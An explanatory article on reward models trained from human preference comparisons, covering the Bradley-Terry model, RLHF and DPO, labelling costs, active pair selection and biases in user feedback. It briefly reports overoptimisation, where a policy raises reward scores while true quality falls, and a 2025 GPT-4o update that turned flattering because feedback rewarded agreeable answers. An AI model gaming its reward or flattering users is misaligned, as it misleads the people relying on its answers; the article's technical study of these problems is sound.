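# Reward models learned from human preferences: cost, bias, disagreement and exploitation in generative AI

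## What is a reward model learned from preferences?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a number estimating how much people would like that output. Developers train it on pairwise comparisons. A hired rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the network until its numbers predict such choices. The developers then use the numbers to train a second network, the generative model, which is called the policy. This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it did much to turn language models that continued any text they were given into assistants that follow instructions.

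In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model behind this method, which infers the strength of competitors from the results of their pairings. Ernst Zermelo had already worked on the idea for tournaments in the 1920s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined the model with deep neural networks, using people's comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the varied requests that customers sent to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, producing InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Developers of image and video generators have since trained their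 systems in the same way, with raters comparing pictures or clips.

### Why nobody writes the reward down

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward, but most things people want from a machine have no such score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct that function. A simple approximation is easy to write, but a robot can often satisfy it without doing what its owner wanted.

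Text poses the same problem. Researchers had long graded machine summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with one a person wrote, but critics had found that it tracks human judgement poorly. Training a model to imitate human writing avoids the need for a measure, but Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym alike, since both depart from the reference text. It also pushes the model towards the bad examples in the data as well as the good ones, they note. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that politeness, tone, safety and creativity are hard to specify as one correct response for a model to copy.

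People can often recognise a good output that they could neither define nor produce. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they knew no way to write a reward by hand. They asked for comparisons because people found these easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and the comparisons were as useful for learning. Comparisons can be easier because the rater does not have to keep the meaning of a seven out of ten steady over hundreds of answers.

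Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's preferences between model answers. Someone asks two models who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma", a former president. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person prefers the second answer, which adds a row to the dataset containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The row does not show whether the person chose that answer for the correct name or for the polite caution.

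### The pipeline, step by step

InstructGPT is still the standard example, and Ouyang and colleagues documented it in unusual detail. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 training prompts. The resulting supervised model later served as both the starting point for the policy and the reference policy, a fixed version that the policy should stay close to during further training.

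The researchers next collected comparisons for 33,000 prompts. Some prompts came from the contractors and others from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's test page, with a cap of 200 prompts per customer. The models produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking is an efficient way to get pairs, since four answers give 6 pairwise comparisons and nine give 36. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it memorised the training data at the expense of new cases) after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step fixed this.

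To build the reward model, the researchers took a supervised model and replaced its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Just before the final layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers (4,096 in the LLaMA 7B model that Liu and colleagues cite). The new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers, and training on the comparisons adjusts its weights along with the rest of the network. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a reward model of the larger size was sometimes unstable.

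In a test that split the contractors into groups, reward models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for contractors whose choices had been in the training data and 69.6% of the time for contractors whose choices had not. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, about 73%. A model predicting one fallible person's choice can hardly do much better than another such person would.

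The last stage, policy training, needs prompts but no human labels. The policy generates an answer to one of 31,000 prompts, and the reward model gives the complete answer a single score. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes a small change to the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's outputs, refit the reward model and train the policy again.

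Having people score everything a policy produces in training would be far too expensive, but with a reward model, Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. Quality also improved greatly. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. Some of the advantage came from length. For their larger feedback-trained model, the preference over the references fell by about 5 percentage points once they controlled for it. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They wrote that their procedure fits a model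 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and made no claim about human values in general.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A comparison contains no number, so something has to connect the rater's choice to the reward model's score. In nearly all of this work the connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

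P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that raters will prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts the chance of a win in the same way.

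Training runs the formula in reverse. The choices are known, and the task is to find scores that make them probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

with the natural logarithm. Take the scores of 2 and 1 again. If the rater did prefer A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater preferred B, the model had given that choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Confident mistakes cost more: with a gap of 3 in the wrong direction the loss is 3.05. After each batch of comparisons the training algorithm changes the network's weights a little in whatever direction lowers the average loss.

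Suppose that 73 out of 100 raters prefer A. The average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1, because a wider gap would reduce the loss on those 73 labels but increase it by more on the other 27. The size of the gap therefore reflects how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is.

The absolute level of the scores has no meaning because the model's predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero should be. Developers therefore set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' demonstrations.

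Real raters fit the formula only roughly. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which they counted as half a vote for each clip, and they dropped pairs that a person could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random. In the unadjusted formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips grows, but people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better. Adjustments like these don't remove the limits of the larger assumption that one scale of quality lies behind everybody's choices.

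### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, the obvious course would be to train the policy for the highest score it can get. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as follows:

maximise: expected reward − beta × KL(policy, reference policy)

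KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one samples outputs from the policy, divides each output's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two policies are identical. Beta sets how heavily the divergence is penalised, so a smaller beta means stronger optimisation of the reward.

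Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety, because a policy trained on reward alone might settle on a single high-scoring answer. It also keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The scores are unreliable for very different outputs, and a policy can raise them while the true quality of its answers falls. This failure is called overoptimisation.

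The objective has an exact solution. For every possible output, take its probability under the reference policy, multiply by exp(r/beta), and then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

new probability = reference probability × exp(r/beta) / Z

where Z is the sum that does the rescaling. Suppose that a prompt has just two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, with scores of 2 and 1, and that beta is 0.5. The gap of 1, divided by beta, becomes 2, and e² is about 7.4. The better-scored answer is now 7.4 times as likely as the other, which gives it a probability of 88%.

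Giving the better answer 88% of the time scores higher than any other mixture once the penalty is subtracted. The average reward is 1.88 and the penalty is 0.16, which leaves 1.72. A policy that always gave the better answer would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.35, leaving 1.65. The unchanged reference policy would score 1.50.

How often the policy gives the better answer depends heavily on beta. At a beta of 1, it gives that answer 73% of the time, which in this example is exactly how often raters would choose it. At a beta of 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time, even though only 73% of raters would choose it. The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy had given the better answer a probability of 1%, training at a beta of 0.5 would raise that to about 7%. Training under this objective reweights answers the model could already produce,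 so an answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its score.

Nobody can compute the solution directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. PPO instead works towards it by sampling answers and adjusting the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO had side effects, including lower scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They undid most of the damage by mixing in some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training.

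### Two shortcuts: best-of-N and DPO

A reward model can improve outputs without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. With the two equally likely answers in the example above, best-of-2 delivers the better one 75% of the time and best-of-4 about 94%, since it fails only if all four samples are the worse answer. However, each reply takes N times as much computation to generate. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of ranking among the main uses of reward models. It also describes a variant in which developers fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring answers, so the extra sampling happens once, during training, instead of for every reply.

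Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, goes the other way and does without the separate reward model. Its starting point is the exact solution given above. If every reward function leads to one best policy, then one can read the equation backwards and recover the reward from the policy:

r(output) = beta × log(policy probability / reference probability) + beta × log Z

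The term with Z is the obstacle, since nobody can compute it. But Z depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the policy's own probabilities and those of the reference policy:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × [log-ratio of preferred output − log-ratio of rejected output])

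where the log-ratio of an output is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

Before training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the predicted preference is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with beta at 0.5 the predicted preference rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41. Each step makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

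In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue, and it was much simpler to run. Both methods rest on the same assumptions about people, so problems with the comparisons affect DPO too. A separate reward model can score outputs that no rater has seen, while standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Zhong and colleagues report that the rewards implicit in DPO-style models generally predict preferences less well than reward models trained for that purpose.

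### Preference rewards beside checkable ones

Since 2025, the field has used a simpler kind of reward alongside preference rewards. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards answers that pass a program's check. The program can compare the result of a calculation with the known solution, or run code against unit tests, small programs that test whether the code behaves as it should. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model, so that a correct answer earns a positive reward and any other answer earns 0. *PaperGym* (2026) calls it the dominant way of training models to reason.

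One attraction of verifiable rewards, according to *K2-Think* (2025), the report on an open reasoning system, is that they avoid the complexity and expense of preference-based training. The system's developers used nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers, covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and questions about tables. Training with verifiable rewards can still involve a reward model. In the recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a fixed rule decides the reward, but the auxiliary network that PPO uses to estimate how well a partial answer will score starts as a copy of a reward model.

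Most published recipes use both kinds of reward, one after the other. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, puts preference tuning before reinforcement learning for both the reasoning and chat versions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the order for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, an earlier recipe from the same institute, as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. It also reports that human raters had little role in producing Olmo 3's preferences. For 125,000 of the pairs, the developers had a large model write the preferred answer and a very small one write the rejected answer, assuming the large model's would be better. For another 125,000, a GPT model judged the answers.

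*Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, kept a full RLHF stage but collected no new human labels for it. It used prompts from an existing public dataset and scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a publicly available reward model, and added a penalty for long answers.

Companies with closed models publish less. The clearest recent statement is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which says the company trains its ChatGPT models on several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI did not disclose how much weight each signal carries, but wrote that the weighting shapes the models' behaviour.

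Whether developers score a response with a learned reward model or a program depends on what a program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) associates learned reward models with open-ended prompts, which have many acceptable answers and no answer key. Conversation, advice, summaries, fiction and the look of an image fall into this category, as does the tone of a reply whose facts a program could verify. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics and coding, developers may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness. It also notes that developers increasingly use rubrics for open-ended tasks. These are written lists of criteria that another language model applies, and they compete with learned reward models. Open-ended requests are common. In the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted in 2022, open-ended generation and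 brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle well, made up about 18%.

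## What do preference data cost, and what does the money buy?

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge the outputs. Published prices for a single pairwise comparison range from about a tenth of a cent for a language model to about $1.50 for a crowdworker. Several teams have measured what the extra money buys.

### What a developer pays for

A comparison needs a prompt, two outputs and a judgment of which is better. Customers may supply the prompts for free, as some did for InstructGPT. Otherwise, contractors or a language model write them. A model generates the outputs, so the only expense is computing time. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) report in *Human or Synthetic?* that generating more than 200,000 short conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model cost about $16, although they threw out roughly half of them, mainly for odd length or repetitiveness.

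When people judge the pairs, their time is usually the largest cost. At an illustrative wage of $15 an hour, a rater who decides in ten seconds costs 4 cents per pair, and one who needs five minutes costs $1.25. A specialist paid $60 an hour costs $5 for the same five minutes. Having three people rate every pair as a quality check triples the cost.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found some prompts whose answers only a specialist could judge. They concluded that anyone unwilling to pay for specialists has to rely on language models equipped with search and other tools.

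Developers also pay for preference data repeatedly, buying new comparisons as training changes the policy's outputs. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports that the makers of Llama 2 and of the Claude models collected human comparisons in weekly batches.

### Published prices

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports that Lee and colleagues, who compared human with AI feedback at Google, paid $0.67 per comparison through Google Cloud's annotation service. It also cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for an example answer written by a person, so a comparison is not obviously cheaper than a written answer.

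Liu, Zeng and colleagues report a price of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and rating times of ten seconds to five minutes. Their annotators checked pairs from existing public datasets, so the price excludes the cost of producing the prompts and outputs. It also excludes the labour of some co-authors, who labelled pairs without pay.

The highest figure, $1.30 per example, is an estimate. Banerjee and colleagues took a 2022 study in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, and divided the workers' pay, at least $60,000, by the number of examples. The result is between $1.30 and $1.55, depending on how one counts the examples. It covers only the workers' pay, but they held whole conversations with the model, which takes longer than picking between two finished answers.

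Preference labels from a language model are far cheaper than human ones. In February 2025 Raghavendra and colleagues paid 0.11 cents for each label from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The AI-labelled pairs in *Human or Synthetic?* cost more, at 1.0 cent each for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries, because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. Judging made up about 99% of the cost. With a single vote, a helpfulness pair would have cost around 0.05 cents.

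### The same budget spent on people or on a model

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labels at equal budgets. Most earlier comparisons used equal numbers of examples, which hides the difference in price. They trained three open base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts, with budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. They also tested human data at $13,000, the estimated price of 10,000 pairs.

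The human comparisons came from existing datasets. The main one for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines, and the main one for summaries came from Stiennon and colleagues. To create the AI comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter model adopted a randomly chosen persona, wrote a conversation or a post, and produced two outputs. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then saw the outputs in random order and chose between them by majority vote. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on the preferred outputs and then applied DPO. A third language model compared the results with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

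With AI-labelled data, most of the improvement in helpfulness came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rates of Llama and Qwen levelled off. Olmo's fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 tier, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Because one small model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all, additional pairs probably contained less and less new information.

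Human data showed the opposite pattern. Budgets of $100 to $1,000 bought only 76 to 769 examples, and the models trained on them barely changed in helpfulness. At $13,000, human data overtook the best AI-labelled result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data did not catch up at any budget. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% before training to 20% with $300 of human data, recovered only at about $7,800, and reached 53% at $15,600, still well below its win rate with a few hundred dollars of AI labels.

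At about one cent each, $100 buys nearly 10,000 AI-labelled helpfulness pairs, about as many as $13,000 buys from people. With similar numbers of pairs, then, the human data were better on helpfulness for two of the three models. They did worse for the same money because each human-labelled pair cost about 130 times as much.

When 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human labels, datasets that mixed human and AI labels nearly always did worse than the better of the all-human and all-AI datasets. On summaries, Llama reached 72% with AI labels alone, 59% with human labels alone and between 52% and 56% with the mixtures. AI labels are so much cheaper that even when 90% of the money goes to people, the dataset holds about 14 AI-labelled pairs for every human one. The experiment mixed the sources without selecting which pairs people would label, so it does not show whether a few well-chosen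 human labels would help.

The result has other limits. An AI judge decided who won, and AI judges have biases. Two of the paper's authors checked the judge by labelling 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the two authors agreed only 60% of the time, so their labels were a weak standard for checking the judge. All the training used DPO on small models, so the result gives little direct evidence about a separate reward model or a large policy.

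The price of a human-labelled pair also matters. The paper tries prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and finds the same pattern. At the $0.67 that Lee and colleagues paid, 10,000 human pairs would cost $6,700, still far more than the AI tiers. At ten cents, the bottom of the Skywork range, they would cost $1,000, and human data would do better than AI data on helpfulness for two of the three models at an equal budget. But ten cents covers only a check of an existing pair, probably a quick one.

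### Comparisons against other kinds of label

A developer can also spend the money on example answers for the model to imitate. Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 training runs on models of under 10 billion parameters to find the best split between examples and comparisons for DPO. Below about 1,000 labels in total, training on examples alone did best. With larger budgets, it was better to spend most of the money on comparisons. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 labels with a quarter spent on examples did as well as 20,000 with three quarters spent on examples.

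Models trained only on comparisons, without any examples, did worse, especially in mathematics, where they often failed to work step by step. Spending less than 10% of the budget on examples before the comparisons improved results on analytical tests by 15% to 20%.

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) use statistics to study a related choice between paying for the true answer and paying less for a judgement of which of two AI guesses is closer to it. They prove that some true answers are necessary, and that comparisons are worth adding only when their information justifies their price. Their theory is about estimating a statistical quantity, such as how strongly hedging is associated with politeness, not about training reward models. But it suggests why the blind mixtures in *Human or Synthetic?* were a weak test of mixing, since the best plan in the theory chooses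 which items get the expensive label.

### Skywork: a small human core

The Skywork project is the largest published attempt to use human labels where they help most. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written at least part of more than 99% of the pairs. The team checked them, kept 26 million, and used those to train eight reward models with up to 8 billion parameters.

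The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Annotators verified one set, following guidelines for each type of task. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. A group of language models labelled a larger set, with similar human-verified pairs in their prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled set, tested it on the human-verified set, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong to use in the next round.

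The second stage needed no human annotators. If the current reward model ranked a pair the same way as its existing label, the pair could stay without relabelling. Otherwise, the language models relabelled it. The team also trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs and used it to filter out labels that conflicted with its rankings.

The paper is unclear about how many pairs people verified. It gives a total of fewer than 500,000, but also reports that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000. If the lower count is right, the paid labour for the 26 million pairs cost no more than about $84,000 at the stated prices.

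The best of the eight models trained only on the curated pairs averaged 85.8 on seven tests of how well a reward model picks the better answer. The best earlier open model, almost nine times its size, scored 73.8. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained by reinforcement learning with the new reward model averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat and instruction following, compared with 34.4 when trained with the better of two earlier Skywork models.

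The team removed parts of the process to find out where the gain came from. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting set brought almost no improvement, whereas about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model. A reward model trained on nearly 40 pooled public datasets was slightly worse than one trained on the best of them alone. In a test on the first round, human filtering added 2.3 points to the average score, while filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1, which may be noise.

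How annotators judged the answers mattered even more, and the expensive time spent checking brought most of the benefit. Quick judgments based only on the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a description of what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, including search and language models. Each group of labels covered a different subset of the data, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance.

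A second measurement supports the use of tools. On objective questions, people working without language models agreed with the team's verified labels 81% of the time, unaided language models 75%, and language models with human-verified examples 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 76%, 63% and 84%. However, the annotators had used language models to produce the verified labels, which gives an advantage to methods that also use them.

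Such cleaning also has a drawback besides its expense. The annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide, so the data were clean partly because they left out cases on which reasonable people differ.

These findings seem to contradict *Human or Synthetic?*, where AI labels provided nearly all the benefit at low budgets, but the two projects used labels for different purposes. Banerjee and colleagues started with untuned base models and used thousands of roughly correct comparisons to teach them to behave like assistants. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with a competent reward model and needed labels that corrected its remaining mistakes. AI labels look like the better first purchase, and carefully checked human labels look better once AI labels stop helping. No experiment has yet tested both stages under one budget.

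### Choosing which pairs to label

If labels are expensive, a developer can try to buy only the informative ones. This is called active selection. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe a loop that runs once for each batch of prompts:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families each answer every prompt.
2. A group of small neural networks scores each answer. Their average is the predicted score, and the spread between them measures the uncertainty.
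3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty answers.
4. A judge decides which of the two is better, and the pair joins the dataset.
5. The small networks train on everything collected so far, and the next batch begins.

The third step determines what the money buys. Suppose that three answers have predicted scores of 2.0 ± 0.2, 1.8 ± 0.2 and 0 ± 1. A rule that favors the best answers will mostly compare the first two. InfoMax, which picks the comparison with the most uncertain outcome, will choose the second and third, because the second answer's plausible chance of winning runs from 65% to 95%, the widest range of any pair. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules in the paper, picks the pair with the largest gap that the uncertainty allows. Here that is the first and third, whose true scores could be as far apart as 2.2 and −1. The other new rule, DRTS, also favors a wide gap but adds some randomness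 to keep the pairs varied.

Among the rules that need only one comparison per prompt, those that chose pairs with wide gaps in quality worked best. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by DPO on each dataset and averaged its scores on four tests. The starting model averaged 0.506. Random pairs raised the score by 0.046, DeltaUCB by 0.120 and DRTS by 0.127. The three established rules, which favor good answers or uncertainty, raised it by 0.016 to 0.023, less than random choice did. Two of them tended to pair strong answers with each other, which gave the model little to learn from.

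Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with the new rules were better than policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. Random choice also did relatively well for reward models, raising the score on a standard test by 0.278, compared with 0.312 for DRTS and 0.339 for DeltaUCB. Variety seems to matter more for a reward model than for a policy, since a reward model has to score many kinds of output.

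The clearest sign of this comes from a label-free method used by the developers of Olmo 3. They paired a large model's answer with one from a tiny model of the same family and assumed that the large model's answer was better. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* tests, this method produced the best DPO policy, with a gain of 0.137, but by far the worst reward model, with a gain of 0.100.

An AI judge supplied all these labels, so the savings have not yet been shown with human raters. The loop also generates thirty answers for each comparison, which makes sense only when labelling costs much more than computing.

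An earlier experiment seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Yang and colleagues had one policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, write eight answers to each prompt. They used the implicit reward that DPO gives every policy to predict the reward gap within each of the 28 possible pairs. Labelling the pair with the smallest predicted gap worked better than choosing a pair at random, and labelling the pair with the largest gap worked worse. They also found it better to spend more of the budget in early rounds than in late ones. All the labels came from a reward model rather than a human rater.

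The two results probably differ because different models predicted the gap. In the earlier experiment, the policy being trained predicted it. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of the update from each pair is proportional to the probability the model gave the wrong outcome. That probability is 50% for a predicted gap of 0 and only 5% for a gap of 3, so a pair the policy already ranks correctly and with confidence changes it about a tenth as much. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a separate scorer predicted the gap, and the policy had yet to learn it. The answers from the thirty models also differed far more in quality than eight answers from one policy do. A developer who copies either rule into the other setting could pay for selection and get worse results than from choosing pairs at random.

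### Why user feedback is cheap but unrepresentative

Judgements from a product's users cost almost nothing, because nobody has to recruit the users or pay for their time. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers, while using the product for their own purposes, so their prompts are real ones.

But users choose whether to click, so those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and a few heavy users can supply a large share of the data. The InstructGPT team limited a similar imbalance by capping the number of prompts per customer. Hired raters have to judge every answer they are given, including dull ones that users would not bother to rate.

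A thumbs-up also contains less information than a comparison. It rates one answer, with no rejected answer to the same prompt, so it cannot be used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a recipe and a thumbs-down to an answer about taxes, the difference may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the quality of the answers.

Cheap preference data can make a model less helpful. The public Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. It counts a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than its rival and still scored higher, since older comments have had longer to collect votes. Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless found that training on SHP left all three of their models below their untrained level on helpfulness at some budgets. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums, keeping only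 clear wins and taking one pair per post did not solve the problem. Comments also gain votes for jokes, visibility and fitting in with the community, and they are not written like an assistant's replies.

Votes on answers from actual assistants have a different weakness, which is that reward models trained on them can be poor at telling substance from style. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of the public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 Arena votes was the best at predicting other Arena votes, getting 69.4% right, but it got only 58.4% on a test of telling substance from style, where guessing would get 50%. The model trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators were given instructions, got 65.5% on the Arena votes and 70.4% on the style test.

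Timing adds to the problem because users usually rate an answer right after reading it, before they have run the code, filed the form or acted on the advice. An answer that only sounds right can therefore earn the same thumbs-up as a correct one. An answer that merely agrees with the user can too, and OpenAI later linked this weakness in the feedback to its flattering GPT-4o update of 2025.

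## What can pairwise comparisons tell a reward model, and what can they not?

A pairwise comparison gives one bit of information, which output won, however much a developer pays for it. A reward model has to turn many such bits into a scale of quality. Comparisons determine some properties of that scale but not others, and buying more comparisons does not always help.

### No common scale across prompts

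Adding 100 to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry predictions unchanged. The amount added can also differ between prompts, because raters compare outputs to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the scores for one prompt and subtracting 50 from those for another would leave every predicted choice the same.

Suppose raters compare two excellent explanations of photosynthesis, then two useless explanations of a tax rule, and 73% of them prefer the same answer in each pair. The comparisons then require a gap of 1 between the scores in each pair. Scores of 2 and 1 fit both pairs perfectly, and the data don't show that the tax answers are useless. Liu and colleagues show that the same limit applies to the weights in the network's last layer. If a feature has the same value for both outputs in each pair, it cancels out of the loss, so the comparisons cannot determine its weight.

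Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't fix the absolute level of their scores. This does no harm in policy training, because the policy also chooses among answers to one prompt, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't affect the choice. It matters when developers use a score by itself, for example to keep every training example that scores above 3 or to chart average reward by topic. The network does produce a level for each prompt, since it applies the same weights to every prompt, but these levels are a by-product of its training.

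### The winner without the reason

Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a rater weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the dataset records only which answer the rater chose. Suppose that raters always choose the correct answer, and that in 90 pairs out of 100 the correct answer is also the longer one. A reward model that scored only length would predict 90% of the choices. Only the other ten pairs could distinguish a preference for correctness from a preference for length, and they would do so less reliably if raters also favored long answers.

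Reward models pick up several of these qualities. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) froze trained reward models and took the numbers that each one computes just before its score. They then trained a small classifier to predict harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity from those numbers, one quality at a time. They ran the same test on five baselines, chat and base models trained as reward models on open-source preference data.

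In the easier version of the test, with two labels per quality, the baseline built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model averaged 75.2%. A public reward model trained from the same chat model on large-scale preference data averaged 79.6%. Its largest lead over the baseline was in harmlessness, at 90.9% against 80.4%, while on correctness it reached only 72.6% against 69.4%. The classifier shows that the network contains information about these qualities, but not that the final score depends on it.

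### Ties and strength of preference

Raters often know how strongly they prefer an output, and some interfaces record this. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, contrasts two scales. The five-point scale in the style of Chatbot Arena has a tie in the middle. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models has no tie, so a rater who sees no difference must still choose one output. Lambert adds that almost everyone then reduces the answers to "preferred" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss, which removes the distinction between "slightly better" and "far better".

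Binary labels can show the strength of a preference only through how many raters share it. For example, 95 out of 100 raters might agree on one pair of answers, but only 60 out of 100 on another. Most public datasets, however, have a single label per pair. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate how many labels it would take to estimate the probability of a choice to within 10 percentage points. A pair that divides raters evenly needs 97 labels for 95% confidence and 34 for 75% confidence. At the $0.67 that Lee and colleagues paid per comparison, labeling one pair 97 times would cost $65.

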